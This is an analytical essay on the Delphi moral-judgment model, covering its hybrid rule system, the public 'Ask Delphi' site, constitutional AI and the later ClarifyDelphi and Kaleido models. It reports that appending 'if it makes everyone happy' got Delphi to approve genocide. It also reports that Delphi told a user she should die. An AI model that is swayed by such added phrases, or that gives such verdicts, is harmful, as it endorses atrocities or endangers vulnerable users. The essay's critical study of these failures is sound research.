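The second system, Delphi-Hybrid, does contain written principles. The researchers took them from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the moral system that thoughtful people already use in everyday life. He summarized it in ten principles, including rules against killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. Delphi-Hybrid leaves Delphi as it is and adds a calculation around it:

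1. GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the event that the user describes. Filters remove any paraphrase whose meaning or length differs too much.
2. A program splits the event at words like "if", "because" and "for" into a main action and the rest.
3. COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of common-sense knowledge, infers what surrounds the event, such as what the person wanted and how others would see them. For killing a bear, its inferences include wanting to protect oneself and having a gun.
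4. The program counts morally important words in these inferences. Hand-written rules based on Gert's principles turn the counts into verdicts. For example, if an event suggests protecting life more strongly than it suggests killing, one rule returns "neutral".
5. Delphi gives its own verdicts on the event, the paraphrases and the parts.
6. The program marks every pair of verdicts that conflict logically, for instance when Delphi judges two paraphrases of the same event differently.
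7. An optimizer decides which verdicts to keep, and the majority among those becomes the answer.

The optimizer solves a maximum-satisfiability problem, or MAX-SAT, which consists of logical conditions on variables that can each be true or false. The task is to choose values that meet as many of the conditions as possible. In the weighted version, some conditions count for more than others.

In Delphi-Hybrid, each verdict *i* has a variable *xᵢ*, which is 1 if the program keeps the verdict and 0 if it drops it. Each conflicting pair has a variable *xᵢⱼ*. The program maximizes

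Σ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σ *xᵢⱼ*, where *xᵢⱼ* ≤ 2 − *xᵢ* − *xⱼ*

The first sum rewards the program for keeping verdicts. The weight *wᵢ* is 3 for Delphi's verdict on the event or a paraphrase, and 1 for its verdict on part of the event or for a verdict from a rule. The second sum adds one point for each conflicting pair in which the program drops at least one verdict. If the program keeps both, the right-hand side of the condition is 0, so the pair adds nothing.

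The program can therefore keep two contradictory verdicts if the penalty for the contradiction is smaller than the penalty for dropping one of them. Dropping a Delphi verdict of weight 3 lowers the total penalty only when that verdict conflicts with at least four others the program is keeping. For a verdict from a rule, the threshold is two conflicts.

### The genocide example

The journal article illustrates the system with "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi alone labels neutral. The system collects eleven verdicts:

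| Source | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi on the original event | neutral | 3 |
| Delphi on two paraphrases | both negative | 3 each |
| Delphi on "mass genocide" | negative | 1 |
| Delphi on "achieve a greater good" | positive | 1 |
| Six verdicts from rules | all negative | 1 each |

Suppose that the neutral verdict conflicts with both paraphrases and all six rules, and that there are no other conflicts. The main options then score as follows:

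| Option | Weight kept | Conflicts avoided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all eleven verdicts | 17 | 0 | 17 |
| Drop the neutral verdict | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| Drop the eight verdicts it conflicts with | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The program drops the neutral verdict. Nine of the remaining ten are negative, so the final answer is negative, as in the article.

This is the right answer, but the system did not need Gert's principles to reach it. Three of Delphi's five verdicts were negative, so a simple majority vote would also have condemned genocide. Delphi had answered one wording of the question incorrectly, and rephrasing the question was enough to expose the mistake.

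The system would face a harder case if Delphi were wrong every time. Suppose Delphi had approved of the event in all three wordings, and each approval conflicted with all six rules, making 18 conflicts. Dropping the three approvals would give a total of 8 + 18 = 26, while dropping the six rules would give 11 + 18 = 29. The program would therefore discard the rules, and most of the remaining verdicts would approve of genocide.

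With these weights, the principles can correct Delphi when it is inconsistent, but they tend to fail when it is consistently wrong. Shared prejudice is more likely to produce consistent errors, since a model that has learned a prejudice may well repeat it in every paraphrase. Jiang and colleagues wanted top-down principles to solve this problem.

A principle's influence also depends on how many versions of it the researchers chose to program. For instance, one version applies "do not kill" to the whole event and another applies it to the parts. Each version adds a verdict, so with ten rule verdicts instead of six, the rules would have won in the hypothetical case, even though nobody's moral views had changed.

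### What the hybrid improved

The researchers tested Delphi-Hybrid on difficult, morally charged queries from the public demo. Five crowdworkers judged each query, and the majority view counted as the correct answer. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7 percent higher than Delphi's on these queries and 2.0 percent lower on a sample from the Norm Bank.

Jiang and colleagues consider this a good trade, because systems that are easier to interpret are often less accurate. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid gives more correct answers overall only when at least 35 percent of queries are difficult. Still, wrongly excusing genocide is worse than misjudging a breach of manners, so a company might reasonably accept more errors in total to avoid the most serious ones.

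These figures compare the complete hybrid with Delphi alone, so the improvement could have come from the paraphrases, the common-sense inferences, the principles or some combination of them. The genocide example suggests that the paraphrases may account for much of the improvement. The natural comparison would have been with a version of the hybrid without the principles.

The researchers added principles because crowds can be prejudiced, but they then used a crowd's judgments as the correct answers when testing whether the principles helped. If a principle had overridden a prejudice that most of the five crowdworkers shared, the test would have counted this as an error. The researchers also chose the weights that worked best on development data, which may be why a principle counts for only a third as much as one of Delphi's direct verdicts.

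The hybrid makes it easier to see where an answer came from. A user can see that a rule against killing counted against an action and that Delphi changed its verdict after a paraphrase. Programmers can also edit a rule they disagree with, which is much harder with 11 billion parameters. But each Delphi verdict in the diagram is still unexplained, and the rules depend on counting words in another model's guesses, which is close to the hand-written programming that the builders had criticized as brittle.

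### Whether this is reflective equilibrium

Jiang and colleagues present the two systems as a first step toward hybrids that "instantiate Rawls's vision". Delphi-Hybrid resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium in that it compares judgments with principles and can reject either, but each rejection applies to only one query. If it drops "do not kill" because someone killed a bear to save a child, the rule is back unchanged for the next query. A person following Rawls's method would add an exception for defending others and then have to consider how far it extends. Delphi's judgments don't change either, so it will make the same mistake the next time someone enters the same words.

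The program also chooses between verdicts without using reasons. In reflective equilibrium, someone might give up a judgment on realizing that it came from fear or self-interest. Delphi-Hybrid drops the verdicts whose removal leaves the highest total score, and the procedure would be the same if the labels had nothing to do with morality.

Researchers could still make revisions outside the program by studying the conflicts it finds, rewriting a rule or collecting new judgments, and running it again. This would be closer to Rawls's method, and it is possible because the rules can be edited. The 2022 paper rightly listed the use of top-down constraints to achieve reflective equilibrium as an open question, and it remained open after the hybrid was built. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (*An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*) call the rule-based part "optional"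 in the notes to Delphi's public code.

The builders had objected to top-down methods because scientists would have to select the principles, but in Delphi-Hybrid they selected the principles themselves. They reply that using Gert's theory is not an endorsement and that other sets of rules would also work. This answer is sufficient for a demonstration. But anyone who put such a system to use would have to settle on one set of rules, and the builders offer no procedure for choosing it.

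Gert's theory makes the choice less arbitrary because he meant to describe a morality that most thoughtful people already accept. But this also limits what his principles can correct. Rawls wanted principles of justice that could overrule popular beliefs. A summary of common morality is less likely to do that than the Declaration of Human Rights, which the researchers used only for testing.

### Written principles in chatbots

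Later AI systems test the builders' claim that machines cannot follow abstract directives. In December 2022, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a method called constitutional AI, in which a language model wrote an answer, criticized it in light of a principle written in ordinary English, and revised it. The researchers then trained the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, a model chose which of two answers better followed a principle, and these choices replaced human ratings of harmlessness in further training.

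Constitutional AI also combines learned judgment with fixed principles, but it introduces the principles during training. Delphi-Hybrid applies its rules each time someone asks a question, and programmers had to translate "do not kill" into word counts beforehand. A model trained with constitutional AI interprets the sentence itself, using what it has learned from large amounts of other text. This method would make little sense if language models could do nothing with abstract instructions, so the strong 2022 claim that they couldn't was out of date within months.

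The weaker claim, that machines have trouble with rules in unfamiliar situations, has held up better. Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), it did so partly because Claude had trouble applying the guidelines to new situations. The Decoder describes the 2023 constitution as basically a list of individual principles.

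Delphi's builders had responded to this kind of difficulty by collecting more examples, whereas Anthropic explained its principles at greater length. It argues that a model needs to understand why its developers want a certain behavior so that it can "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules". Anthropic still relies heavily on examples, however. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses the constitution to generate training data and to rank Claude's responses.

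The builders tended to group abstract principles with specific rules and contrast both with examples. Anthropic's experience suggests that the difference between principles and rules matters. A specific rule is easy to check but may give a bad result in a case its author did not foresee. A broad principle covers more cases, but the model has to judge what it requires in each one, and people may disagree about whether the model judged correctly.

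Anthropic has specific rules, called "hard constraints", for a few cases in which a mistake could be very harmful. For example, Claude must never provide meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). Hard constraints are not supposed to be weighed against anything, whereas enough conflicting verdicts can outweigh any rule in Delphi-Hybrid. But Claude still learns these constraints through training, which does not guarantee that it will always follow them.

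OpenAI has published a similar document, the Model Spec, since 2024. Two leading companies therefore rely on written principles, which is good evidence that they find them useful, but their documents cannot show how reliably the models follow them. *CORDA* found that safety training can override a prompt's moral priorities, which gives some reason to doubt that reliability. So the difficulty Delphi's builders identified in applying general principles when they conflict has lessened but remains.

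When Anthropic replaced Claude's constitution, it came closer to reflective equilibrium than Delphi-Hybrid does in one respect, because it rewrote its principles after seeing how they worked in practice. But the company did the rewriting itself, which raises the Delphi builders' original worry about scientists imposing their own values. The law scholar Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, praises the document for making the company's choices visible, but points out that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of users'. Readers can object to this priority now that it is in writing, but they have no vote on whether it stays.

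## The defense that Delphi was a research prototype

Most people encountered Delphi through its website, "Ask Delphi", and much of the press criticism was about the answers it gave there. The builders replied that Delphi was a research prototype. They meant that they had built it to study what machines can learn about human morality, that it was not a moral authority, and that nobody should use its output as advice. Even if the builders intended all of this, the website could still have led visitors to treat Delphi as an authority.

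### The public release

Ask Delphi opened on 14 October 2021, the day the first paper came out. Visitors clicked a button marked "Ponder", and the verdict appeared after the words "Delphi says". Each answer had a link for sharing it on Twitter, according to The Verge's *The AI oracle of Delphi uses the problems of Reddit* (2021). On 17 October, Downes copied the site's description of the model as "a computational model for descriptive ethics" in *Ask Delphi* (2021).

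Visitors soon began posting Delphi's worst answers. The Verge reported that Delphi approved of a well-known white supremacist slogan, ranked being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay, and called eating babies "okay" for someone who was "really, really hungry". Futurism's *Scientists Built an AI to Give Ethical Advice* (2021) reported that Delphi answered "It's okay" to "a white man walking towards you at night" but gave a plainly racist answer about a Black man.

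Anyone could reproduce some of the failures by adding a phrase to an action. Almost any action, including genocide, got an approving answer when followed by "if it makes everyone happy", and "making pancakes" got the answer that it was rude when followed by "without apologizing".

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) added a disclaimer within days. By 20 October, when The Verge's article appeared, the site described the program as "intended to study the promises and limitations of machine ethics". Futurism quoted another warning, that visitors should not use the beta version "for advice, or to aid in social understanding of humans". Colin Allen and Brett Karlan recount in Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* that AI2 then added terms and conditions with three checkboxes that visitors had to click through before asking anything.

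Metz (2021) covered Delphi in the New York Times on 19 November, in *Can a Machine Learn Morality?* By then the researchers had relabeled it "a research prototype designed to model people's moral judgments" and changed "Delphi says" to "Delphi speculates". The blog post *Can Artificial Intelligence Learn Morality?*, which reproduces the article, also quotes the new disclaimer: "Model outputs should not be used for advice for humans". According to Nautilus, by January 2022 each answer came with a note that Delphi had extrapolated it from a survey of American crowdworkers.

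AI2 changed the software as well as the wording. Version 1.0 had labeled it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children, but that answer was gone by version 1.0.4. The site stayed popular. GeekWire counted three million unique queries in the first few weeks, and the builders' count passed four million by July 2022.

### What the builders intended

Liwei Jiang, the paper's first author, told Futurism that Delphi was "not built to give people advice". She called it a research prototype for investigating how AI systems could come to understand social norms and ethics. She said the demo was meant to highlight the wide gap between machine and human moral reasoning.

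Many people had assumed that AI2 was building a replacement for human moral judgment. Yejin Choi, who led the project, told GeekWire that this was "an irrational response". She said that people treat each other in ethically informed ways without any one of them being an authority over the rest. She compared training Delphi to teaching a child right from wrong.

The builders were already calling Delphi a prototype in their first paper, before the bad press. AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo* quotes the sentence: "Our prototype model, Delphi, demonstrates strong promise of language-based commonsense moral reasoning." Their emphasis later changed. In the October paper, they advertised strong promise and accuracy of up to 92.1 percent. The terms for version 1.0.4 described the purpose as studying the promises "and more importantly, the limitations" of modeling moral judgments. Jiang's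 account of the demo as a display of the gap between machines and people fits those terms better than it fits the paper.

The builders were fairly open about what they hoped would follow the prototype. Choi described Delphi to the Times as a first step toward AI systems that are "more ethically informed, socially aware and culturally inclusive". According to the Times, the team hoped for an ethical framework that could go into any online service, robot or vehicle. These statements concern guidance for machines, but in Carnegie Council's *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Allen described the aim as at least a moral "decision-assistant". His reading goes further than the builders' statements, but it is easy to reach when the public uses Delphi by typing dilemmas into a box.

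The builders have never ruled out machine advice. In their 2025 article, they leave it to public debate whether an improved successor should advise people. This is consistent with their defense, since they can object to advice from an unreliable model while accepting that a reliable one might give it. But it makes their objection depend on Delphi's quality, whereas many of the critics would object however good the model became.

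Mike Cook, an AI researcher quoted in AI Weirdness, rejected the word "prototype" because he thought "there's no possible “working” version of this", not because the system was bad or unfinished. Whether he is right depends on what the finished model is supposed to do. A working version is possible if the model is meant to predict what American crowdworkers will say about an action, and researchers can measure how close they are to it. But there is no agreed way to tell whether a model gives correct moral answers. The builders said they wanted to predict what crowdworkers would say, and the defense is believable as an account of their intentions.

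### The design of the website

The website is harder to defend. Choi compared Delphi to a child, and she is right that a person can have some moral sense without having authority over others. But inviting the public to submit dilemmas to a system named after the most famous oracle of the ancient world suggested that its answers had authority.

GeekWire reported that AI2 had intended the site primarily for AI researchers, but little about the launch version suited them. Researchers don't particularly need a link that posts each verdict to Twitter, and the phrase "Delphi says" made each verdict sound like a pronouncement. The Verge compared the experience to using a Magic 8-Ball, a toy that answers any question.

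The site also put no limit on subject matter. When GeekWire's reporter asked whether universal healthcare should be a basic human right, Delphi answered "It should." It answered "They shouldn't" when asked whether drug addicts should be jailed. These are policy disputes, while most of the Norm Bank concerns everyday conduct, and Delphi's answers did not indicate the difference. Even after adding the warnings, AI2 (2021) still described Delphi in its December newsletter as "capable of suggesting moral judgments about any situation a user describes".

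Two reporters ended their articles by asking Delphi about itself. GeekWire's reporter asked whether it is a good idea to teach artificial intelligence right from wrong, and the answer was yes. The Verge's reporter entered "using AI to make moral judgements about human behavior" and got the answer "It's bad". Both were more or less joking, but the joke depended on the site being set up like an oracle.

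Other features did suit a research project. The site asked visitors whether they agreed with each verdict, which gave the researchers a second opinion. The blog post *Can Artificial Intelligence Learn Morality?* shows how this could work. The blogger asked whether he or his wife should get the only available dose of the vaccine, and disagreed with the verdict.

AI2 could have built more of the site around that question by asking visitors for their own judgment before showing them Delphi's prediction, so that they would see themselves as testing a model. It could also have started with a closed version for researchers. Changing "says" to "speculates" helped because it put the hedge in the answer itself. But the site's design at launch undermined the defense that Delphi was a research prototype, and the builders came close to admitting this with their later changes.

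### Whether people follow a machine's moral advice

The defense relies heavily on disclaimers. Karlan, a philosopher then at the University of Pittsburgh, doubted that they would work. He told Futurism that people who know little about AI would see "Delphi says X" and assume the statement had moral authority, whatever warnings surrounded it. He considered the language research worthwhile but thought that putting its results in moral terms made them riskier.

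Allen and Karlan also pointed out that the visitors who exposed Delphi's failures were trying to break it. Someone who typed in an ordinary problem would probably get a sensible answer, and so have less reason to doubt the next one. A good model that rarely fails may mislead people more in this way than a bad one.

In the best-known experiment on the question, reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) gave 767 Americans one of two versions of a dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Before answering, each participant read a short argument for or against the sacrifice. ChatGPT wrote all the arguments, but the researchers told some participants that the text came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

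Participants tended to move toward whichever side they had read, even when they knew a chatbot had written it. About 80 percent said the text had not influenced them. But when the researchers asked what they would have answered without it, their answers still leaned toward the advice they had read.

That last result counts most against disclaimers, because readers who are warned not to rely on an answer can't discount an influence they haven't noticed.

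There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to Delphi. First, ChatGPT gave arguments, and a person who changes their mind after reading a good argument has not necessarily deferred to anyone. Delphi answered in two or three words, so a visitor who followed it would have had little to go on except its supposed authority. Second, the experiment tested a label naming the source, which is weaker than an explicit warning that the output may be offensive and should not be used as advice. The experiment is good evidence that identifying the source as a machine does little, but it does not show how much a strong warning would do.

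Later work suggests that people have become more willing to see moral expertise in language models. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion and colleagues took 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times, and had 900 Americans rate advice from Appiah and from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

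The study measured what people thought of the advice, and they might still have hesitated to act on it. Even so, it shows how much Delphi's warnings relied on its mistakes to persuade people. A visitor who had just read that violent potato mashing was immoral hardly needed a disclaimer to distrust Delphi. Readers of GPT-4o's answers had no such mistakes to alert them, and it is much harder for a notice to persuade them to ignore advice they find better than a professional ethicist's.

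The accounts visitors published in 2021 are mostly reassuring. Downes tried several examples and found the answers generally good, with some poor ones on trickier questions. The Times reported that Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, tested Delphi for consistency. According to its answers, he should not kill one person to save another, should kill one to save 100, and should not kill one to save 101. These visitors were testing the model, and none of them seems to have been tempted to follow its advice.

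But academics and reporters who write about a website are unlikely to be typical of its users. One software developer asked Delphi whether she should die so that she wouldn't burden her friends and family, and it answered that she should. She may also have been testing it, but someone in despair could have typed the same words, and the program had no way to distinguish the two. If only one in a thousand of the first three million queries was sincere, 3,000 of them were.

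AI2 could have foreseen such use, since the site invited questions about what to do and answered them. By 2025 Jiang and colleagues were citing people's reliance on chatbots as a reason for research like theirs. Ask Delphi opened a year before ChatGPT, when asking a chatbot for personal advice was much less common. But if people will take advice from a general chatbot, they will also take it from a program that only returns moral verdicts.

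### Who answers for a verdict

Zeerak Talat, the lead author of the critics' paper, told the Times, "We can't make machines liable for actions," and said that there are always people directing and using them. On this view, responsibility always lies with people, and the difficulty is deciding which ones.

It is clearer who could fix problems with the website than the critics' paper suggests. AI2 chose to publish Delphi, ran the site and could change it. When people complained about the answers, AI2 added filters and updated the model, and the Times noted that a later version might answer the developer's question differently.

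That is only part of what people expect from someone who gives moral advice. If a friend had told the developer that she should die, she could have demanded to know why, and the friend would have had to defend the statement or take it back. But Delphi could have produced that judgment without a crowdworker having written it, and no researcher had approved it. AI2 could apologize for the answer and correct it, but it could not give reasons for the view because nobody had held it.

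The disclaimers also shift some of the responsibility to visitors. A visitor who has ticked three boxes agreeing that the output may be harmful has less reason to complain about it. That seems fair to someone who deliberately got Delphi to approve of genocide, but much less fair to someone who asked a sincere question and believed the answer.

It is less clear who is responsible for Delphi's verdicts once the model is used outside AI2's website. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as open-source and propose using it as a component of other systems. If a company built it into a chatbot that then gave cruel advice, the company could blame the model, and the researchers could reply that they had warned everyone not to use it for advice. Calling Delphi a prototype would not resolve the dispute, because the label describes what the researchers were doing, and the company may be doing something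 else. A law or a contract could resolve it by making whoever deploys the model liable for its verdicts.

### What public testing contributed

The builders' best reply is that they learned a great deal by opening the model to the public. Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.1 percent of the time in the laboratory, but GeekWire reported that the figure fell to a little over 80 percent on the queries people typed. At that rate, four million queries would have produced close to 800,000 wrong answers, more than twice as many as at the laboratory rate.

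Part of the drop must come from visitors trying to fool the model. Still, the Norm Bank's own test items could not have revealed the drop, because they resembled the training data. The researchers also used the public queries to retrain the model, which produced Delphi+.

Outside criticism also came faster. Talat gives a timeline in *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (Jiang and Talat, 2023), a joint talk by a builder and a critic. A friend mentioned Delphi to Talat on 16 October, the future co-authors held their first call around 20 October, and they released a draft response on 7 November, 24 days after the launch. They could try the model themselves as well as read the paper. At the time, companies often prevented critics from doing this with company systems.

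It is unclear how much of this required a site open to everyone. Allen and Karlan report that the researchers conceded mistakes in a blog post and said they had been surprised by how hard people tried to expose Delphi's limitations. Allen and Karlan found the surprise hard to excuse. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay within 24 hours because of its racist and sexist tweets, and anyone who knew that could have expected something similar. A few dozen invited testers would very likely have discovered that adding "if it makes everyone happy" led Delphi to excuse genocide, since ordinary visitors discovered it within a week.

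A small group of invited testers would have taken a long time to write the 78,000 or so queries behind Delphi+, and would have had a narrower idea of what people ask. The sensible course was probably to run a closed test first to remove the obvious failures, and then a public one under the later wording. AI2 seems to have drawn a similar lesson, as GeekWire reported that it was changing its review process for new public programs.

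The builders continued to offer public demos. In the 2023 talk, Jiang presented Kaleido, a later model that lists the values, rights and duties relevant to a situation, and gave the address of a website where anyone could try it. One of her slides carried the familiar warning "Not Intended for Advice", along with a limit that Delphi never had, "Goal is not to output judgment".

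## Later models that ask for context or return several values

Members of the Delphi team later worked on several projects that changed what a moral model returns. In December 2022, five months after the revised Delphi paper, some of them released a system that asks the user a question. Another of these projects, Kaleido, followed in September 2023. By 2024, two of Delphi's builders and others were arguing that language models in general should represent more than one moral view.

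### Asking for the missing context

The critics had objected that a short description leaves out facts that a moral judgment may depend on. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Valentina Pyatkin and six colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the Delphi paper, agree and cite Talat and colleagues. Their system shows Delphi's verdict on a situation, asks the user a question about that situation, adds the reply to the description, and runs Delphi again.

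A question is worth asking if different answers would lead to different verdicts. Offering someone a cup of coffee is friendly if the person is a colleague and irresponsible if the person is a toddler, so "Who did you offer it to?" is a good question. "When did you offer it?" is a poor one, because hardly any answer would matter. The researchers built this idea into the training:

1. A question model writes a question about a situation.
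2. An answer model makes up two replies, one that should strengthen the usual judgment and one that should weaken it.
3. A filter removes replies that contradict the situation or add nothing to it.
4. Another model merges the situation with each reply into one phrase, such as "offering coffee to a toddler".
5. Delphi estimates how likely each phrase is to be bad, okay or good.
6. The question model gets a larger reward the more these two sets of probabilities differ, and training makes rewarding questions more likely.

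The researchers measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, with their average, *M*:

½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

The result is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical and about 0.69 (with natural logarithms) if they have nothing in common. With made-up probabilities, the coffee example works out as follows:

| Question | Reply | Bad | Okay | Good | Divergence |
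|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| | A toddler | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | |
| When did you offer it? | In the morning | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| | Late at night | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | |

Before this stage, the question model learned from crowdworkers, who imagined that a colleague had come to them for advice. For each of 6,425 situations, five workers each wrote a question. Two or more of them wrote exactly the same question in only 10 percent of situations. This somewhat supports the critics' claim that nobody can know in advance which missing facts will matter, although differently worded questions often had the same aim. For "tipping people decently", for example, three of the five workers asked about the quality of the service.

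To test ClarifyDelphi, the researchers had people judge 500 new situations and then say whether they could think of one answer to the system's question that would reverse their judgment and another that would make them more certain of it. They could think of both for 44 percent of ClarifyDelphi's questions, compared with 34 percent for a question model without the reward training and 37 percent for one that always asked a question beginning with "why".

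The reward training helped, but asking "why" every time did almost as well. For 53 percent of ClarifyDelphi's questions, people could not think of any answer that would change their minds. No system could reduce that figure to zero, since some acts, such as poisoning a child, are wrong whatever the answer. But some of the questions were weak. Most people told that someone had stolen money from their parents would first want to know why, but the system's question was how they did it. After the answer that the money came from a wallet, its next question was how much they took.

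Part of the problem is that ClarifyDelphi's reward was based on Delphi's verdicts. The researchers also tried a system that wrote many questions and picked the one whose simulated answers made Delphi's verdicts diverge most. Those answers changed Delphi's verdict 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for ClarifyDelphi, yet people found the system's questions less useful. Delphi sometimes changes its verdict for no good reason. For example, it gave a negative verdict on drum practice at 12:30 but not at 12:15, so a model rewarded for such changes could learn to ask for the exact time.

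ClarifyDelphi answers the context objection better than Delphi did, because the user can supply facts the first description left out. But the user still tells only one side of the story. The system also gives its first verdict before asking anything, so a user who stops there gets the same answer Delphi would have given. The researchers could have avoided this by withholding the verdict until the user replied.

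### Listing values

Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) went further in *Value Kaleidoscope*, which introduced a model called Kaleido. They started from value pluralism, the view that there are several genuine values and that they don't all reduce to a single higher one. Given a lie told to protect a friend's feelings, Kaleido might list honesty as opposing the lie and the friend's well-being as supporting it. It also lists rights (claims people have against others) and duties (obligations people owe). It marks each item as supporting the act, opposing it or possibly doing either, and adds a sentence of explanation.

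The situations in its training data came from Delphi's public website. The researchers filtered 1.3 million queries down to 31,000, taking most of them from the less toxic and less sexually explicit ones. GPT-4 then wrote 218,000 values, rights and duties for these situations, at a cost of about $1,044. The researchers chose GPT-4 because it listed a wider range of considerations than people usually did, and because paying people to write that many would have cost too much.

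They trained Kaleido on the results, in versions with 60 million to 11 billion parameters. When a user enters a situation, the system writes 100 candidate items, discards those that seem irrelevant or repetitive, and shows the rest.

Using GPT-4 as the source instead of a narrow group of crowdworkers made Kaleido dependent on a commercial model whose training the researchers had not controlled. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's lists might favor the values of majority groups, and they ran two checks.

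For the first, three crowdworkers reviewed each item in a tenth of the data. All three rated the item good 91 percent of the time and accepted its label (supports, opposes or either) 87 percent of the time. They suggested a missing value, right or duty in only 0.35 percent of cases.

For the second check, the researchers recruited 613 Americans and tried to include marginalized groups. The participants agreed with the listed items 81 percent of the time and said a perspective was missing 30 percent of the time. Agreement was lower partly because the question was harder. A person can accept that loyalty is relevant to a situation without agreeing with the list's statement about it. Many of those who reported a missing perspective did not say what it was. Even so, the 30 percent figure makes it hard to accept 0.35 percent as a measure of how complete the lists are.

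Sorensen and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. Liberals agreed with about 83 percent of the items and conservatives with 80 percent. But groups with similar averages can still disagree about particular items. In a situation about helping a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals agreed that there was a duty to protect life, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives. The numbers are small, and the researchers picked this example because the gap was unusually large.

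### Kaleido against GPT-4

The researchers also asked people to compare Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. In the table, a score above 50 means people preferred the system to GPT-4. GPT-4 listed 7.0 items on average.

| System | Items listed | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido, 11 billion parameters | 8.3 | 58.3 | 71.1 | 62.5 |
| Kaleido, 3 billion | 8.2 | 55.5 | 65.1 | 58.9 |
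| Kaleido, 3 billion, longer lists | 11.1 | 58.0 | 86.1 | 69.0 |
| Kaleido, 3 billion, shorter lists | 5.0 | 39.0 | 27.4 | 32.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0 | 39.5 | 49.0 | 39.8 |

List length clearly influenced the ratings, since the same Kaleido model beat GPT-4 when it listed eight or eleven items and lost when it listed five. Length was not the only factor, because GPT-3.5 wrote longer lists than GPT-4 and still lost. Kaleido seems to have been about as good as GPT-4 at this task, which is impressive for a much smaller model that anyone can inspect.

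A list of values can also contain errors that are easy to miss. One of ten randomly chosen outputs concerned high-fiving someone because their dog had died. Kaleido listed compassion and gratitude, and marked both as supporting the high five. Most readers would have laughed if Delphi had answered "it's kind", but Kaleido's answer comes with an explanation that sounds reasonable until the reader remembers the act.

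Another danger is false balance, where a model generates a respectable-sounding reason for something indefensible. Sorensen and colleagues tested Kaleido on ten plainly bad acts, including genocide, and ten plainly good ones. The model produced no support for the bad acts and no opposition to the good ones. The researchers rightly call this limited evidence, since the test used only 20 short phrases, without the misleading additions that had caused errors in Delphi.

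### From values back to a verdict

Although the researchers did not build Kaleido to give judgments, they showed that it could. They multiplied each item's relevance, *R*, by its valence, *V* (how far it supports or opposes the act), and added the results:

*V*(act) = Σ *R*(item) × *V*(item)

Suppose honesty has a relevance of 0.9 and a valence of −0.8 for the lie to a friend, while the friend's well-being has a relevance of 0.8 and a valence of 0.7. The total is −0.72 + 0.56 = −0.16, slightly against the lie. A user who thinks honesty should not count here can set its weight to zero, which changes the total to 0.56, in favor of the lie. Delphi's users could not see or change what had counted against an act.

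The formula has no separate term for importance. A promise to water a neighbor's plants and the need to save a life may both be relevant to a decision, but they do not matter equally. Kaleido learned relevance by predicting whether GPT-4 had listed an item for a situation. Its relevance scores correlated only weakly, at 0.25 to 0.31, with the share of people who considered an item relevant. Adding the scores also puts every value on a common scale, which many value pluralists say is impossible.

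This method predicted crowdworkers' verdicts less accurately than Delphi did. It scored 77.9 percent on the ETHICS part of the Norm Bank, compared with Delphi's 86.2, and 48.2 percent on Social Chemistry, compared with Delphi's 78.0. The gap is expected because Delphi had trained on those datasets and Kaleido had not.

The method did better at recognizing disagreement. Its verdict became less certain when the listed values conflicted, and this happened more often in situations labeled ambiguous or controversial in other researchers' data. Rystrøm had found no such relation for Delphi, though he tested it on political questions.

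### Three kinds of pluralism

Returning several values is only one way for a model to represent moral disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three. The first is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable.

| Kind | What the model does | Criticism of Delphi it could answer | What someone must choose |
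|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable answers | A single verdict shuts out disagreement | Which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a requested perspective | One group's views are applied to everyone | Which perspectives to allow |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a population does | A verdict hides how opinion is divided | Which population to match |

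Kaleido comes closest to Overton pluralism, although it lists considerations rather than giving the complete answers that the definition requires. Such a model can show a user why thoughtful people disagree, which would have been a better response to the query about abortion than either of Delphi's verdicts. But a developer has to decide which views count as reasonable. The *Roadmap* suggests polling people and setting a minimum level of support. If 5 percent of people defend an act, their view meets a threshold of 3 percent but not one of 10 percent.

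Steerable pluralism would help someone whose customs differ from those of American crowdworkers. It also makes clear that an answer depends on a point of view, since the user has asked for a particular one. But it risks stereotyping, because a model told to answer as a Catholic or as a resident of Japan may present a single opinion as the group's, even though its members disagree.

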